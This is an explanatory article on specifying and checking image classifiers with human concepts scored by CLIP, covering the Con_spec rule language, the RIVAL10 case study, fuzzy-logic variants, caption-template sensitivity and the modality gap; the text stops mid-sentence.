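# Using CLIP and similar vision-language models to specify and check image classifiers in human concepts

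## Why describe an image classifier's correct behaviour in concepts, and what does CLIP add?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as truck, car, cat or ship. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute their outputs through long chains of arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, often millions of them, until the outputs match the labels that people gave to example pictures. Engineers put such networks into cars, aircraft and medical equipment, where somebody has to state in advance what the program should do and then check whether it does. People state these requirements in words, but the program receives only numbers. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) gives the example "Always detect pedestrians", where no number among the raw pixels stands for "pedestrian".

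People can describe a classifier's correct behaviour using concepts, meaning properties that they can name and see in an image, such as "wheels", "ears" or "metallic". A second network, trained on images and captions together, measures how well each concept fits a given image. The best-known network of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. With CLIP, a computer can check a rule such as "anything the classifier calls a truck should look more as if it has wheels than ears".

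### From pixels to a class

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, or as three such numbers in a colour picture. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is therefore 150,528 numbers. The classifier turns these into one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes the classifier as an approximation, learned from examples, of the function by which humans label images. Nobody has written that human function down, which makes it hard to specify what the classifier should do.

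It helps to cut the network in two. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, treat a classifier as an encoder followed by a head. The encoder turns the pixels into an embedding, a much shorter vector of numbers by which the network represents the picture. The head turns the embedding into class scores. In symbols,

$$f(x) = f_{head}(f_{enc}(x)).$$

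In the classifier they study most closely, the embedding has 512 numbers and the head is a single linear layer, so each of the ten class scores is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. The encoder does almost all of the visual processing. The individual numbers in an embedding usually have no names, and a person learns almost nothing from reading them.

### What a formal check needs

In ordinary software, a specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a program should do. In 1949, Alan Turing proved that a small routine of his always stops and always returns the factorial of its input (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*). He could prove this because "factorial" is defined independently of the routine.

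A specification usually has a precondition, which defines the inputs it covers, and a postcondition, which the outputs for those inputs must meet. In a toy example from Albarghouthi, a program adds 1 to its input $x$, the precondition is $x \leq 0.1$, and the postcondition is that the result is at most 1. The program violates this specification because $x = 0.1$ gives 1.1. An input like this, which meets the precondition but whose output breaks the postcondition, is called a counterexample.

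Formal verification is the search for a proof that no counterexample exists. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a verifier as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check, then returns yes or no, typically with a counterexample when the answer is no. Testing can try only a finite number of inputs, whereas a proof covers every input that meets the precondition, usually infinitely many. The method scales to real software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites seL4, a complete operating-system kernel that its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification.

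For some neural networks, correct behaviour can be specified directly in terms of the inputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard benchmark in which a network advises an aircraft how to avoid a collision. The network's five inputs are measurements such as the distance to the other aircraft, the angles between the two and their relative speeds. Its engineers wrote nine properties, one of which forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. They could express this property as intervals on the five inputs and a condition on the output because the network receives distance and angle as inputs.

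A truck classifier receives 150,528 pixel values, not concepts such as "wheels". The natural precondition would be "$x$ is a picture of a truck", but there is no known way to write that as a condition on the pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, make this point with stop signs. A pixel-level definition would have to capture every position, shape and orientation in which a stop sign can appear, and anyone who had such a definition could program the detector directly, without machine learning.

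Breaking the object into parts does not solve this problem. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives a logical formula for a pedestrian as an object that has two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head, with its limbs and torso connected. The logic is sound, but the formula contains the predicate "Leg", and a leg is as hard to define in pixels as a pedestrian. Defining a truck by its wheels has the same problem. A wheel looks like a dark disc from the side and a narrow upright block from the front, a kerb may hide half of it, and its pixel values at dusk have little in common with those at noon. A vocabulary of concepts therefore can't be used for checking until something connects the words to the pixels.

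### The usual substitute: small pixel changes

Faced with this, most verification research on image classifiers has settled for a property that needs no words at all. The property is robustness: small changes to the pixels should leave the prediction alone. For a chosen image $x^*$ and a small distance $\varepsilon$, the requirement is that for every image $x$,

$$d(x^*, x) \leq \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x^*).$$

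Here $d$ measures how far apart two images are, pixel by pixel. In Albarghouthi's example, $x^*$ is a handwritten 7 made of 784 greyscale pixels, each a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Under the specification, every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1 should get the same label as the original.

This is worth proving because neural networks are known to change their answer after alterations no human would notice, and an attacker can exploit that. But the formula only checks that the classifier's answers agree with each other, not that they are correct. A classifier that labels a picture of a truck "ship" satisfies the specification if it also labels all the near-copies "ship", and a program that answers "ship" to every picture satisfies it everywhere. The region is also tiny in human terms. Photographing the same truck again from one step to the left would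 probably change many pixels by more than 0.1, so the second photograph would fall outside the guarantee. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) calls existing specifications of this sort "overfitted". The formula also doesn't test whether the classifier responded to the truck or to the road under it.

Cordeiro and colleagues classify robustness as a geometric property, one that does not depend on what the data mean. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) attributes its popularity to researchers settling for properties that did not require them to characterise a set of images, a problem they had not solved.

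Xie and colleagues proposed using a second neural network to supply the missing definition, an idea that leads directly to CLIP. If a network $g$ is trained to recognise stop signs, the requirement on the driving network $f$ is that whenever $g(x)$ is "yes", $f(x)$ must be "decelerate". Any proof is then relative to $g$, because where $g$ misses a stop sign, the rule places no requirement on $f$ and the proof can still succeed. They recommend training $g$ on different data from $f$ to avoid systematic errors. The practical drawback is the work of training separate detectors, since a detector for stop signs cannot help with a rule about wheels.

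### How CLIP puts words and pictures in one space

CLIP stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying texts from the internet, without having annotators sort the images into classes. To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query.

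CLIP has two encoders. One turns an image into an embedding and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length, so that a picture and a sentence become vectors in one shared space. Training pulls the matching ones together. Each step takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes a similarity score $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every text $j$, which gives $N^2$ scores. Only $N$ of those belong to real pairs. For image $i$ the training penalty is

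$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)},$$

which is small when the image's own caption scores far above all the others in the batch. The number $\tau$ sets how sharply differences in score count, and training adjusts it along with everything else. A mirror-image penalty makes each text pick out its own image, and the procedure averages the two. This is the "contrastive" part of the name. With the batch size that Radford and colleagues used, 32,768, each image has to find its caption among 32,768 candidates, and every batch holds more than a billion wrong pairings.

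OpenAI first tried training a network to predict the exact wording of each image's caption. The network learned slowly because people write such varied text alongside images. CLIP is instead trained to predict only which text belongs to which image, a much easier task that taught the network to recognise objects several times more efficiently.

The score $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors $a$ and $b$,

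$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so doubling every number in an embedding leaves its cosine with any other vector unchanged.

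After training, CLIP can sort images into classes that nobody chose beforehand. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a truck." and "A photo of a cat.", and picks the class whose caption has the highest cosine similarity to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled examples from the task. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with a thousand classes, the best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2% accuracy without any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images, about the same as a well-known earlier network trained on all of them. However, Radford and colleagues found the same method quite weak at counting objects and recognising German traffic signs, which matters to anyone writing rules about road scenes.

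The image encoder works as it does in an ordinary classifier, and the captions replace the head. Each caption's embedding serves as the weights for one class, so writing a new caption creates a new part of the classifier.

### A small example, with invented numbers

Real CLIP embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but suppose they had three. Suppose the image encoder turned a photograph into (2, 2, 1), a vector with Euclidean length 3, and the text encoder gave the four embeddings below.

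| Text | Embedding | Length | Dot product with image | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "truck" | (1, 2, 2) | 3 | 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |
| "cat" | (2, −1, 2) | 3 | 4 − 2 + 2 = 4 | 4/9 ≈ 0.44 |
| "wheels" | (0, 4, 3) | 5 | 0 + 8 + 3 = 11 | 11/15 ≈ 0.73 |
| "ears" | (4, −3, 0) | 5 | 8 − 6 + 0 = 2 | 2/15 ≈ 0.13 |

The first two rows show zero-shot classification. "Truck" scores higher than "cat", so the predicted class is truck. The last two rows use the same arithmetic, although "wheels" and "ears" are not classes. The formula is the same whether a text names a whole object, a part, a colour or a material, and Mangal and colleagues build on this. For this photograph, the statement "wheels scores higher than ears" is true, and a computer established that from two text vectors and one image vector.

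### What text saves

Before models like CLIP, a researcher who wanted to find how a network represents "striped" had to collect pictures of striped things. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, did this with sets as small as 30 images from a search engine, and trained a simple detector on the network's internal numbers to tell them from random pictures. Collecting 30 images is little work for one concept, but it adds up over dozens, and measuring how often such a detector is right requires far more labels. RIVAL10, a thoroughly annotated dataset from *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) that is used throughout this field, has about 26,000 images, with labels for 18 attributes such as wheels and ears and an outline around the region where each attribute appears.

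With CLIP, a user can add a new concept by describing it in a sentence. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, stress that this requires no example images. The caveat about Xie's stop-sign detector applies here too, because "wheels" in a rule now means whatever CLIP learned about wheels from captions on the web. Someone without labelled images has no direct way to notice when that differs from what people mean by the word.

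A concept check through CLIP has four steps. The first is to choose a phrase, such as "wheels". CLIP then scores an image against that phrase, giving 0.73 in the invented example. Next, a rule relates such scores to the classifier's output, for instance "if the prediction is truck, then wheels scores higher than ears". Mangal and colleagues designed a small logical language, Con_spec, for writing these rules. Finally, a program either evaluates the rule on a collection of images or tries to prove it for a whole region of embeddings at once.

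## How is a rule about concepts written so that a machine can check it?

Con_spec has two kinds of basic statement. A strength predicate, $A > B$, is true of an image when concept $A$ scores higher on it than concept $B$. The statement $predict(c)$ is true when the classifier assigns the image to class $c$. The words "not", "and" and "or" join these into longer rules. The grammar that Mangal and colleagues define contains nothing else.

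To name the image $x$ explicitly, they write $>(x, con_1, con_2)$ for "$con_1$ scores higher on $x$ than $con_2$", where both concepts come from a fixed list. Likewise, $predict(x, c)$ means that the classifier assigns $x$ to class $c$. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are rules, then $\neg E_1$ ("not"), $E_1 \wedge E_2$ ("and") and $E_1 \vee E_2$ ("or") are rules too, so rules can be any length. An "if … then" rule $E_1 \Rightarrow E_2$ is shorthand for $\neg E_1 \vee E_2$. The grammar contains no numbers, so it cannot express "wheels scores above 0.5". It also has no way to refer to time, so rules about successive video frames need a larger language.

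### What makes a rule true

A written rule has no truth value until someone supplies a classifier $f$, an image $v$ and a concept representation map $rep$, the function that gives every concept a score on every image. A computer can then work out the truth value piece by piece:

- $con_1 > con_2$ is true if $rep(con_1)(v) > rep(con_2)(v)$.
- $predict(c)$ is true if $c$ alone has the highest class score in $f(v)$. If two classes tie for the top, it is false for both.
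- "Not", "and" and "or" have their ordinary logical meanings.

The rule $predict(truck) \Rightarrow wheels > ears$ can be checked on the photograph from the invented example, where "wheels" scored 0.73 and "ears" 0.13. If the classifier outputs "truck", both halves are true and the rule holds. With the same output, the rule would fail if the two scores were swapped. If the classifier outputs "cat", the rule holds whatever the scores are, because an "if … then" statement with a false "if" part counts as true.

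Mangal and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of the map $rep$ open. It can be CLIP's cosine similarity between the image and a phrase, or a separate neural network for each concept, like the stop-sign detector of Xie and colleagues. The same written rule can be true under one map and false under another, so any result about a rule also depends on the map.

So far this covers one image. To make a claim about a classifier in general, its author also has to name an input scope $B$, the set of inputs for which the rule is supposed to hold. The classifier satisfies a rule $e$ over $B$, in symbols $(f, rep, B) \models e$, if

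$$\forall x \in B.\; [\![ e ]\!](f, x, rep) = \text{True},$$

where the double brackets mean "the truth value of $e$". The scope can be a set of test photographs, in which case a computer simply evaluates the rule on each one. It can be a region containing infinitely many inputs, which calls for a proof. It can even be every possible grid of pixels, but Mangal and colleagues found that too strong a demand, since most such grids are not meaningful pictures and failures on them are of no use to anyone.

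A rule is satisfied over a set of images only if it holds on every image in the set. RIVAL10 has 502 test photographs of trucks, for example, and a rule that holds on 501 of them is not satisfied over that set. For a finite set, it is therefore useful to also report a satisfaction probability, which is the share of images on which a strength predicate is true.

### Rules in two directions

The rule $predict(truck) \Rightarrow wheels > ears$ makes a concept ordering necessary for an answer. Mangal and colleagues call rules of this form formal explanations, on the view that a classifier which obeys them predicts "truck" for the "right" reasons, although the formula itself only requires the prediction and the ordering to occur together. Their other example makes concepts sufficient for an answer. For a classifier that chooses between cat, dog, bird, car and truck, they write

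$$hasCon(metallic) \wedge hasCon(wheels) \wedge \neg hasCon(ears) \Rightarrow predict(truck) \vee predict(car),$$

where $hasCon(A)$ is meant to express that the image contains concept $A$.

*Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair of forms for traffic signs. If a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign, and if it is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign. The second rule shows that a necessary condition can also be written with its concepts on the left. Likewise, "if truck, then wheels above ears" is logically the same as "if wheels is not above ears, then not truck". Dankworth and colleagues prove that any formula built from concept statements and class statements can be rewritten as a set of if-then rules with the concepts on the left and the classes on the right.

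Necessary and sufficient conditions catch different mistakes. A necessary condition for "truck" can catch a cat that the classifier calls a truck, because ears will probably outscore wheels. It can't catch a truck that the classifier calls a cat, because it applies only when the prediction is "truck". A program that answers "ship" to every picture therefore passes this check, as it passed the earlier robustness test. A sufficient condition can catch that program but not one that always answers "truck", so a usable specification needs both kinds of rule. Mangal and colleagues report formal checks only for necessary conditions, but note that sufficient conditions can also be encoded for a solver.

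### When does an image "have" a concept?

$hasCon$ is an abbreviation, because the grammar has no statement about a single concept. Mangal and colleagues define it as a chain of comparisons:

$$hasCon(x, con) := \bigwedge_{con_i \in Concepts,\; con_i \neq con} >(x, con, con_i)$$

Under this definition, an image has a concept if that concept outscores every other concept on the list. Taken literally, this makes the "if" part of the example rule above false for every image, because $hasCon(metallic)$ requires metallic to outscore wheels and $hasCon(wheels)$ requires the reverse. Every classifier therefore satisfies the rule, including one that labels all trucks "dog". Dankworth and colleagues warn about the same effect in their experiments, where a rule can reach perfect compliance because its "if" part is never true.

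The repair that Mangal and colleagues adopt is to compare a concept only with concepts that are irrelevant to the image. In the five-class example the list is metallic, wheels and ears, and ears is the one that has no business on a truck or a car. $hasCon(metallic)$ then shrinks to $metallic > ears$ and $hasCon(wheels)$ to $wheels > ears$, which can both be true. The third part, $\neg hasCon(ears)$, needs a comparison set of its own, since ears can't compete with itself. If its rivals are metallic and wheels, then $\neg hasCon(ears)$ already follows from $wheels > ears$ and can go. What remains is

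$$(metallic > ears) \wedge (wheels > ears) \Rightarrow predict(truck) \vee predict(car).$$

This version constrains the classifier, but the rule's author has to decide which concepts are irrelevant before knowing what is in the picture. In practice, the author fixes the comparison set for the classes the rule is about. A single set can't work for everything, because if the irrelevant concepts are compared only with each other, one of them always scores highest (barring ties), and the image "has" it by definition.

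The negation $\neg(A > B)$ means that $A$ scores no higher than $B$, not that $A$ is missing. In a photograph that clearly shows a horse's ears and tail, at least one of $ears > tail$ and $tail > ears$ must still be false. $A > B$ can also be true when the image contains neither $A$ nor $B$. For example, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025), which builds on Con_spec, reports that $tail > beak$ held on a large share of correctly classified trucks.

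Strength predicates depend only on the ranking of the concepts. Two images with the same ranking satisfy exactly the same strength predicates, even if every score is high for one image and close to zero for the other. Con_spec can therefore express that "wheels" fits an image better than "ears" does, but not that the image contains no wheels.

### The case study: ten classes, eighteen concepts

Mangal and colleagues tested the language on RIVAL10, a dataset of ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with about 21,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. They used the dataset's 18 attributes as the concepts. Ten are parts of an animal or a vehicle (wheels, wings, tail, horns, mane, beak, ears, floppy-ears, long-snout and colored-eyes), and eight describe shape, surface or markings (tall, long, rectangular, metallic, hairy, wet, patterned and text). These attributes are a sensible vocabulary for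 the classes, since *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* reports that a simple linear classifier given only the human attribute labels, and no pixels, picks the right class 93.3% of the time.

Mangal and colleagues derived the rules for this case study from the labels instead of having an expert write them. They counted a concept as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the training images of that class have it. Each pair of a relevant and an irrelevant concept gives one strength predicate that should hold on images of the class. For trucks, 6 relevant and 12 irrelevant concepts give 72 predicates, including $wheels > wings$ and $metallic > tail$. Hu and colleagues print the full list of relevant concepts, and the other counts can be calculated from it.

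| Class | Relevant concepts | Relevant × irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| truck | wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long, tall | 6 × 12 = 72 |
| car | wheels, metallic, rectangular | 3 × 15 = 45 |
| plane | wings, metallic, long, tall | 4 × 14 = 56 |
| ship | metallic, rectangular, wet, long, tall | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| cat | ears, colored-eyes, hairy | 3 × 15 = 45 |
| dog | long-snout, floppy-ears, ears, hairy | 4 × 14 = 56 |
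| equine | long-snout, ears, tail, mane, hairy | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| deer | long-snout, horns, ears, hairy | 4 × 14 = 56 |
| frog | wet | 1 × 17 = 17 |
| bird | wings, beak, patterned | 3 × 15 = 45 |
| All classes | | 522 |

Some of these predicates look odd. Cats have tails, but "tail" missed the 70% mark for cats and so counts as irrelevant. $ears > tail$ is therefore an expected ordering even for a cat whose tail fills the frame. Tails and wheels are likewise treated as irrelevant for planes. For frogs, the 17 predicates together amount to the literal, unrestricted form of $hasCon(wet)$, so "wet" should rank above "patterned" and "colored-eyes" even when the frog is dry and spotted and its eyes are clearly visible.

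Under the 70% rule, a concept can count as irrelevant even if it is present in two thirds of the pictures, and as relevant even if it is missing from a quarter of them. Mangal and colleagues argue that with an ideal concept representation map, every sensible predicate for a class would hold with probability 1.0. The 70% rule doesn't support that, because even a map that matched human judgement perfectly would not necessarily score "text" above "horns" for a truck with no writing on it.

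The labels are also imperfect. Hu and colleagues describe them as the work of domain experts, but the paper that introduced the dataset reports hiring workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, after a qualification test of 20 images. On check images with known answers, 81% of the attributes that workers marked were present, and workers marked 84% of the attributes that were present. In a second round, workers outlined each marked attribute, which could remove false marks but not recover missed ones. Missed marks can push a concept below the threshold for the relevant list. At 84% recall, a concept visible in 80% of a class's photographs would be marked in about 67% of them and left off the list.

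A CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder supplies the concept scores. Used as a zero-shot classifier, it labels 98.79% of the test images correctly. The classifier being checked is a ResNet18, which labels 96.73% correctly. Its developers trained it on all of ImageNet and then fitted only its last layer to the ten RIVAL10 classes. Because RIVAL10 consists of ImageNet pictures, some of its test images were probably in the ResNet18's earlier training data, so the 96.73% figure may overstate its accuracy on new images.

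### Orderings, cut-offs and degrees of truth

Most people would state a rule about trucks as "a truck has wheels", without mentioning ears. To check this rule, a computer needs a cut-off score above which an image counts as "has wheels". Dankworth and colleagues use this approach, training a small linear classifier for each concept on labelled images, with an output between 0 and 1. Their rule "not octagonal implies not stop sign" is actually about the absence of a concept. The approach requires labelled images for every concept, and someone has to choose the cut-off.

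An ordering needs neither, and it is also unaffected by anything that shifts all the scores on an image equally. If a dim photograph gets lower scores for every phrase by the same amount, each strength predicate keeps its truth value, whereas a fixed cut-off might change "has wheels" to "has no wheels". But an ordering assumes that the scores of different phrases are comparable. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) describes a classifier that works from CLIP's concept scores and rescales each concept separately, so that its scores on the training images run from 0 to 1. Suppose that "wheels" ranges from 0.18 to 0.30 on those images and "ears" from 0.16 to 0.23. A photograph scoring 0.24 for wheels and 0.22 for ears satisfies $wheels > ears$. After rescaling, the scores are 0.50 and 0.86, and the predicate is false. Con_spec doesn't determine which version is right, because that choice is part of defining $rep$.

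Scores from 0 to 1 also allow a third option, fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) compare ordinary yes/no logic with three standard versions of fuzzy logic, which differ in how they compute "and" and "or". Suppose "wheels" is true to degree 0.8, "metallic" is true to degree 0.6, and the classifier gives "truck" 0.3. If "$a$ implies $b$" is computed as "not $a$, or $b$", the rule "wheels and metallic imply truck" has the following truth values.

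| Logic | How it computes "$a$ and $b$" | "Wheels and metallic" | Whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, cut-off 0.5 | both reach the cut-off | true | false |
| Yes/no, cut-off 0.7 | both reach the cut-off | false | true |
| Łukasiewicz | $\max(0, a+b-1)$ | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Gödel | $\min(a, b)$ | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Product | $a \cdot b$ | 0.48 | 0.66 |

With yes/no logic, the verdict flips when the score cut-off moves from 0.5 to 0.7. Fuzzy logic gives a result that changes more gradually with the scores, but whoever writes the rule has to choose which version of fuzzy logic to use, and in this example that choice changes the result from 0.40 to 0.90.

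Schwalbe and colleagues measured how much a monitor improves when its rule is written in fuzzy logic instead of yes/no logic. They took two networks that locate people in photographs and used the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. The monitor raised an alarm wherever a network's internal values indicated a body part but the network detected no person. Switching from yes/no to Łukasiewicz logic, a kind of fuzzy logic, slightly raised the chance that a randomly chosen faulty image gets a higher alarm score than a sound one, from 0.619 to 0.632 for one network and from 0.671 to 0.690 for the other. With the alarm threshold left at its default of 0.5, the gain was much larger. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of faults caught, rose from 0.146 to 0.282 and from 0.421 to 0.557. With the best threshold for each method, the difference nearly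 vanished (0.455 against 0.462, and 0.749 against 0.752). So fuzzy logic mostly makes up for a badly chosen threshold. Dankworth and colleagues instead use fuzzy logic to search for image changes that break a rule.

Con_spec has no cut-off that could be set wrongly, but its strength predicates are still either true or false, so a lead of 0.001 counts the same as a lead of 0.5. Mangal and colleagues found that some rules failed by only a small margin, so they suggested a "soft" version of the predicate.

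### Who writes the rules, and what if they are wrong?

Mangal and colleagues expect experts in the application to supply the concepts and predicates, as in other verification work. Hu and colleagues consider this a weakness of the method because the concepts people choose "may be incorrect", and they plan to use vision-language models to generate concepts instead. That would save work, but it would also make the rules less independent of the scores, because a model that wrongly associates two things could generate a faulty rule and then produce scores that support it.

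A strength predicate can fail because of a fault in the classifier, the scores or the rule itself. Mangal and colleagues give $hairy > metallic$ for trucks as an example of a "nonsensical" predicate, which ought to fail. Other failures are harder to explain. The ResNet18 classified 474 of the 502 truck photographs correctly, and on those most of the 72 predicates held often. The exceptions were $metallic > tail$ and predicates with "text", such as $text > horns$. Hu and colleagues conclude that the ResNet18 has trouble identifying text. But Mangal and colleagues had already found that the "text" predicates did poorly on trucks when the scores came from CLIP alone. The more likely causes are CLIP's score for "text" and the decision to expect text on every truck.

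A wrong rule is harder to notice when the classifier satisfies it than when the classifier violates it, and the classifier gets credit for satisfying it. Schwalbe and colleagues raise a related worry about rules on human anatomy. A rule that people have certain limbs reflects its author's idea of a typical person, so a safety guarantee based on it may not cover people who look different.

Many sound rules also have exceptions. Schwalbe and colleagues give "Cars usually have wheels" as one example, but Con_spec has no word for "usually". A truck parked in deep snow may show no wheels. If $rep$ scored only what is visible, the order of wheels and ears would be close to arbitrary because neither is in the picture, and $predict(truck) \Rightarrow wheels > ears$ could fail even though the classifier was right.

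An author can exclude such pictures from the input scope if there is a way to recognise them. The author can also add alternatives, as in $predict(truck) \Rightarrow (wheels > ears) \vee (rectangular > ears)$, but each one makes the rule easier to satisfy and so less likely to catch a mistake. A third option is to stop requiring that the rule hold for all images. Schwalbe and colleagues replace "for all" with an average of truth values, and when each truth value is 0 or 1, that average over a set of images is the satisfaction probability. The author then needs a cut-off again, to decide what share is high enough.

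If CLIP supplies the scores, the truck in the snow may satisfy the rule even though its wheels are hidden. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared images of one class that show a given concept with images of the same class that do not. On two datasets, one of them a collection of bird photographs, CLIP's average scores for the concept were almost identical in both groups. If the same is true of trucks, the truck in the snow will score high on "wheels" because CLIP associates trucks with wheels.

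## How does CLIP turn a phrase into a score, and does the score match what people see?

To give each concept a score on each image, Mangal and colleagues build a concept representation map from CLIP in four steps:

1. Insert the concept's name into a list of caption templates, such as "a photo of the {}.", "a blurry photo of a {}." and "a doodle of the {}.".
2. Turn each caption into an embedding with CLIP's text encoder.
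3. Average these embeddings. The average represents the concept.
4. Take the cosine similarity between this average and the embedding of the image.

In symbols, if $cap(con)$ is the set of captions for a concept and $g^{txt}$ and $g^{img}$ are CLIP's two encoders,

$$\overline{con} = \frac{1}{|cap(con)|}\sum_{t \in cap(con)} g^{txt}(t), \qquad rep(con)(x) = \cos\big(g^{img}(x),\, \overline{con}\big).$$

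They average the embeddings because each wording of a concept gives a slightly different one. Their list has 69 templates, so the 18 RIVAL10 concepts require 1,242 captions, which need to be embedded only once. Each new image then takes one pass through the image encoder and 18 cosine similarities.

Many of the resulting captions are odd. Seven of the 18 concepts are adjectives, but only six templates end in "{} object", the form that suits an adjective. Most captions for "wet" therefore read like "a painting of a wet." Fourteen templates describe drawings, paintings, cartoons and other non-photographic pictures, although RIVAL10 consists of photographs. *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models* (2023) found that a similarly mismatched template, "satellite photo of a {}.", biases results on ImageNet, which contains few satellite photos. The paper weights the templates and drops those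 with low weights. *CARPRT* (2026) weights the templates separately for each class. Both methods are designed to improve classification, so neither establishes which captions work best for a part or a material.

*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) embeds each attribute without a template, because shared wording would make the scores of different attributes rise and fall together. This matters less for a strength predicate, which compares two scores, because wording that raises both equally doesn't change their order.

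### How a caption can reverse a rule

In this example, the invented image embedding (2, 2, 1) from earlier belongs to a photograph of a truck, and we test the rule $wheels > wings$. The four caption embeddings below are also invented, and each has length 7.

| Caption | Embedding for "wheels" | Cosine | Embedding for "wings" | Cosine | $wheels > wings$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of the {}." | (2, 6, 3) | 0.90 | (3, 2, 6) | 0.76 | true |
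| "a photo containing the {}." | (2, 6, −3) | 0.62 | (2, 3, 6) | 0.76 | false |
| Average of the two | (2, 6, 0) | 0.84 | (2.5, 2.5, 6) | 0.77 | true |

The photograph and the rule stay the same, but the answer changes with the caption. Averaging settles the matter in favour of "wheels", though for a slightly strange reason. The two cosines for "wheels" average 0.76, exactly the same as the two for "wings". "Wheels" wins only because its captions disagree more. For captions of equal length, the cosine with the average embedding is

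$$\cos(x, \overline{con}) = \frac{\text{average of the separate cosines}}{R},$$

where $R$ is the length of the averaged vector as a fraction of the length of one caption's vector. If all the captions point the same way, $R$ is 1. The more they scatter, the smaller $R$ becomes and the higher the final score. Averaging the cosines instead of the embeddings would have given a tie. Con_spec counts any lead, however small, so this choice can decide a predicate.

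Real CLIP models are also sensitive to wording. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) show a photograph of a dog that CLIP classifies correctly when the captions are "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a frog", but as a frog when they are "photograph of the dog" and "photograph of the frog". They report that changing the caption template can lower a model's accuracy by more than 6%. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) suggests that the geometry of the embeddings may partly explain this, since a small shift in a text embedding can move it across a decision boundary even if the meaning hasn't changed. A rule's author can check for this problem by evaluating the rule once per template. If $wheels > wings$ holds under 67 of the 69 templates, the result depends little on wording. If it holds under only 40, the templates give conflicting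 results that the average doesn't show.

### Why a single cosine says little

The invented scores so far range from 0.13 to 0.90, but real scores are much closer together. With the standard CLIP models, the cosine between a photograph and a text is usually between 0.1 and 0.4, and even a caption that fits perfectly scores far below 1.

One reason is the modality gap. CLIP's image embeddings are in one region of the shared space and its text embeddings are in another, and Chowers and colleagues report that a flat boundary can separate the two. Researchers commonly measure the gap as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) compared 560 concept phrases with CLIP captions for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that the cosine similarity between a phrase and its nearest class caption averaged 0.71, with a low of 0.42. A phrase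 is therefore usually closer to some other text than to a picture of the thing it names.

This can happen even though training pulls matching images and texts together, because the training penalty depends only on how an image's own caption scores relative to the other captions in the batch. If every score rises or falls by the same amount, the penalty stays the same. Chowers and colleagues argue that an untrained CLIP already places images and texts in two tight, separate clusters. Under certain assumptions, they prove that training then aligns the clusters in every direction except the one that separates them. The cause is still disputed, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes experiments that give evidence against the starting positions as an explanation.

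Small differences are enough for classification because CLIP magnifies them. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* multiplies the cosines by 100 before using them further. Applying the exponential function from the training penalty to these scaled scores would give a caption with a raw cosine of 0.27 $e^{5} \approx 148$ times the weight of a caption at 0.22.

A fixed threshold on the raw cosine has to work within this narrow band, which moves from picture to picture. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) measured the cosine between photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and the names of the objects labelled in them. The average cosine fell as the number of objects in a photograph grew. Beyond six to eight objects, the names of objects that were present scored about the same as they did on images of random noise. With a threshold low enough to detect the wheels in a busy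 street, CLIP would also detect wheels in noise.

An ordering avoids part of this problem. Suppose that all the text embeddings shift by the same vector $v$, and that $v$ is at right angles to every difference between two texts. The squared distance from an image $x$ to a text $t$ becomes

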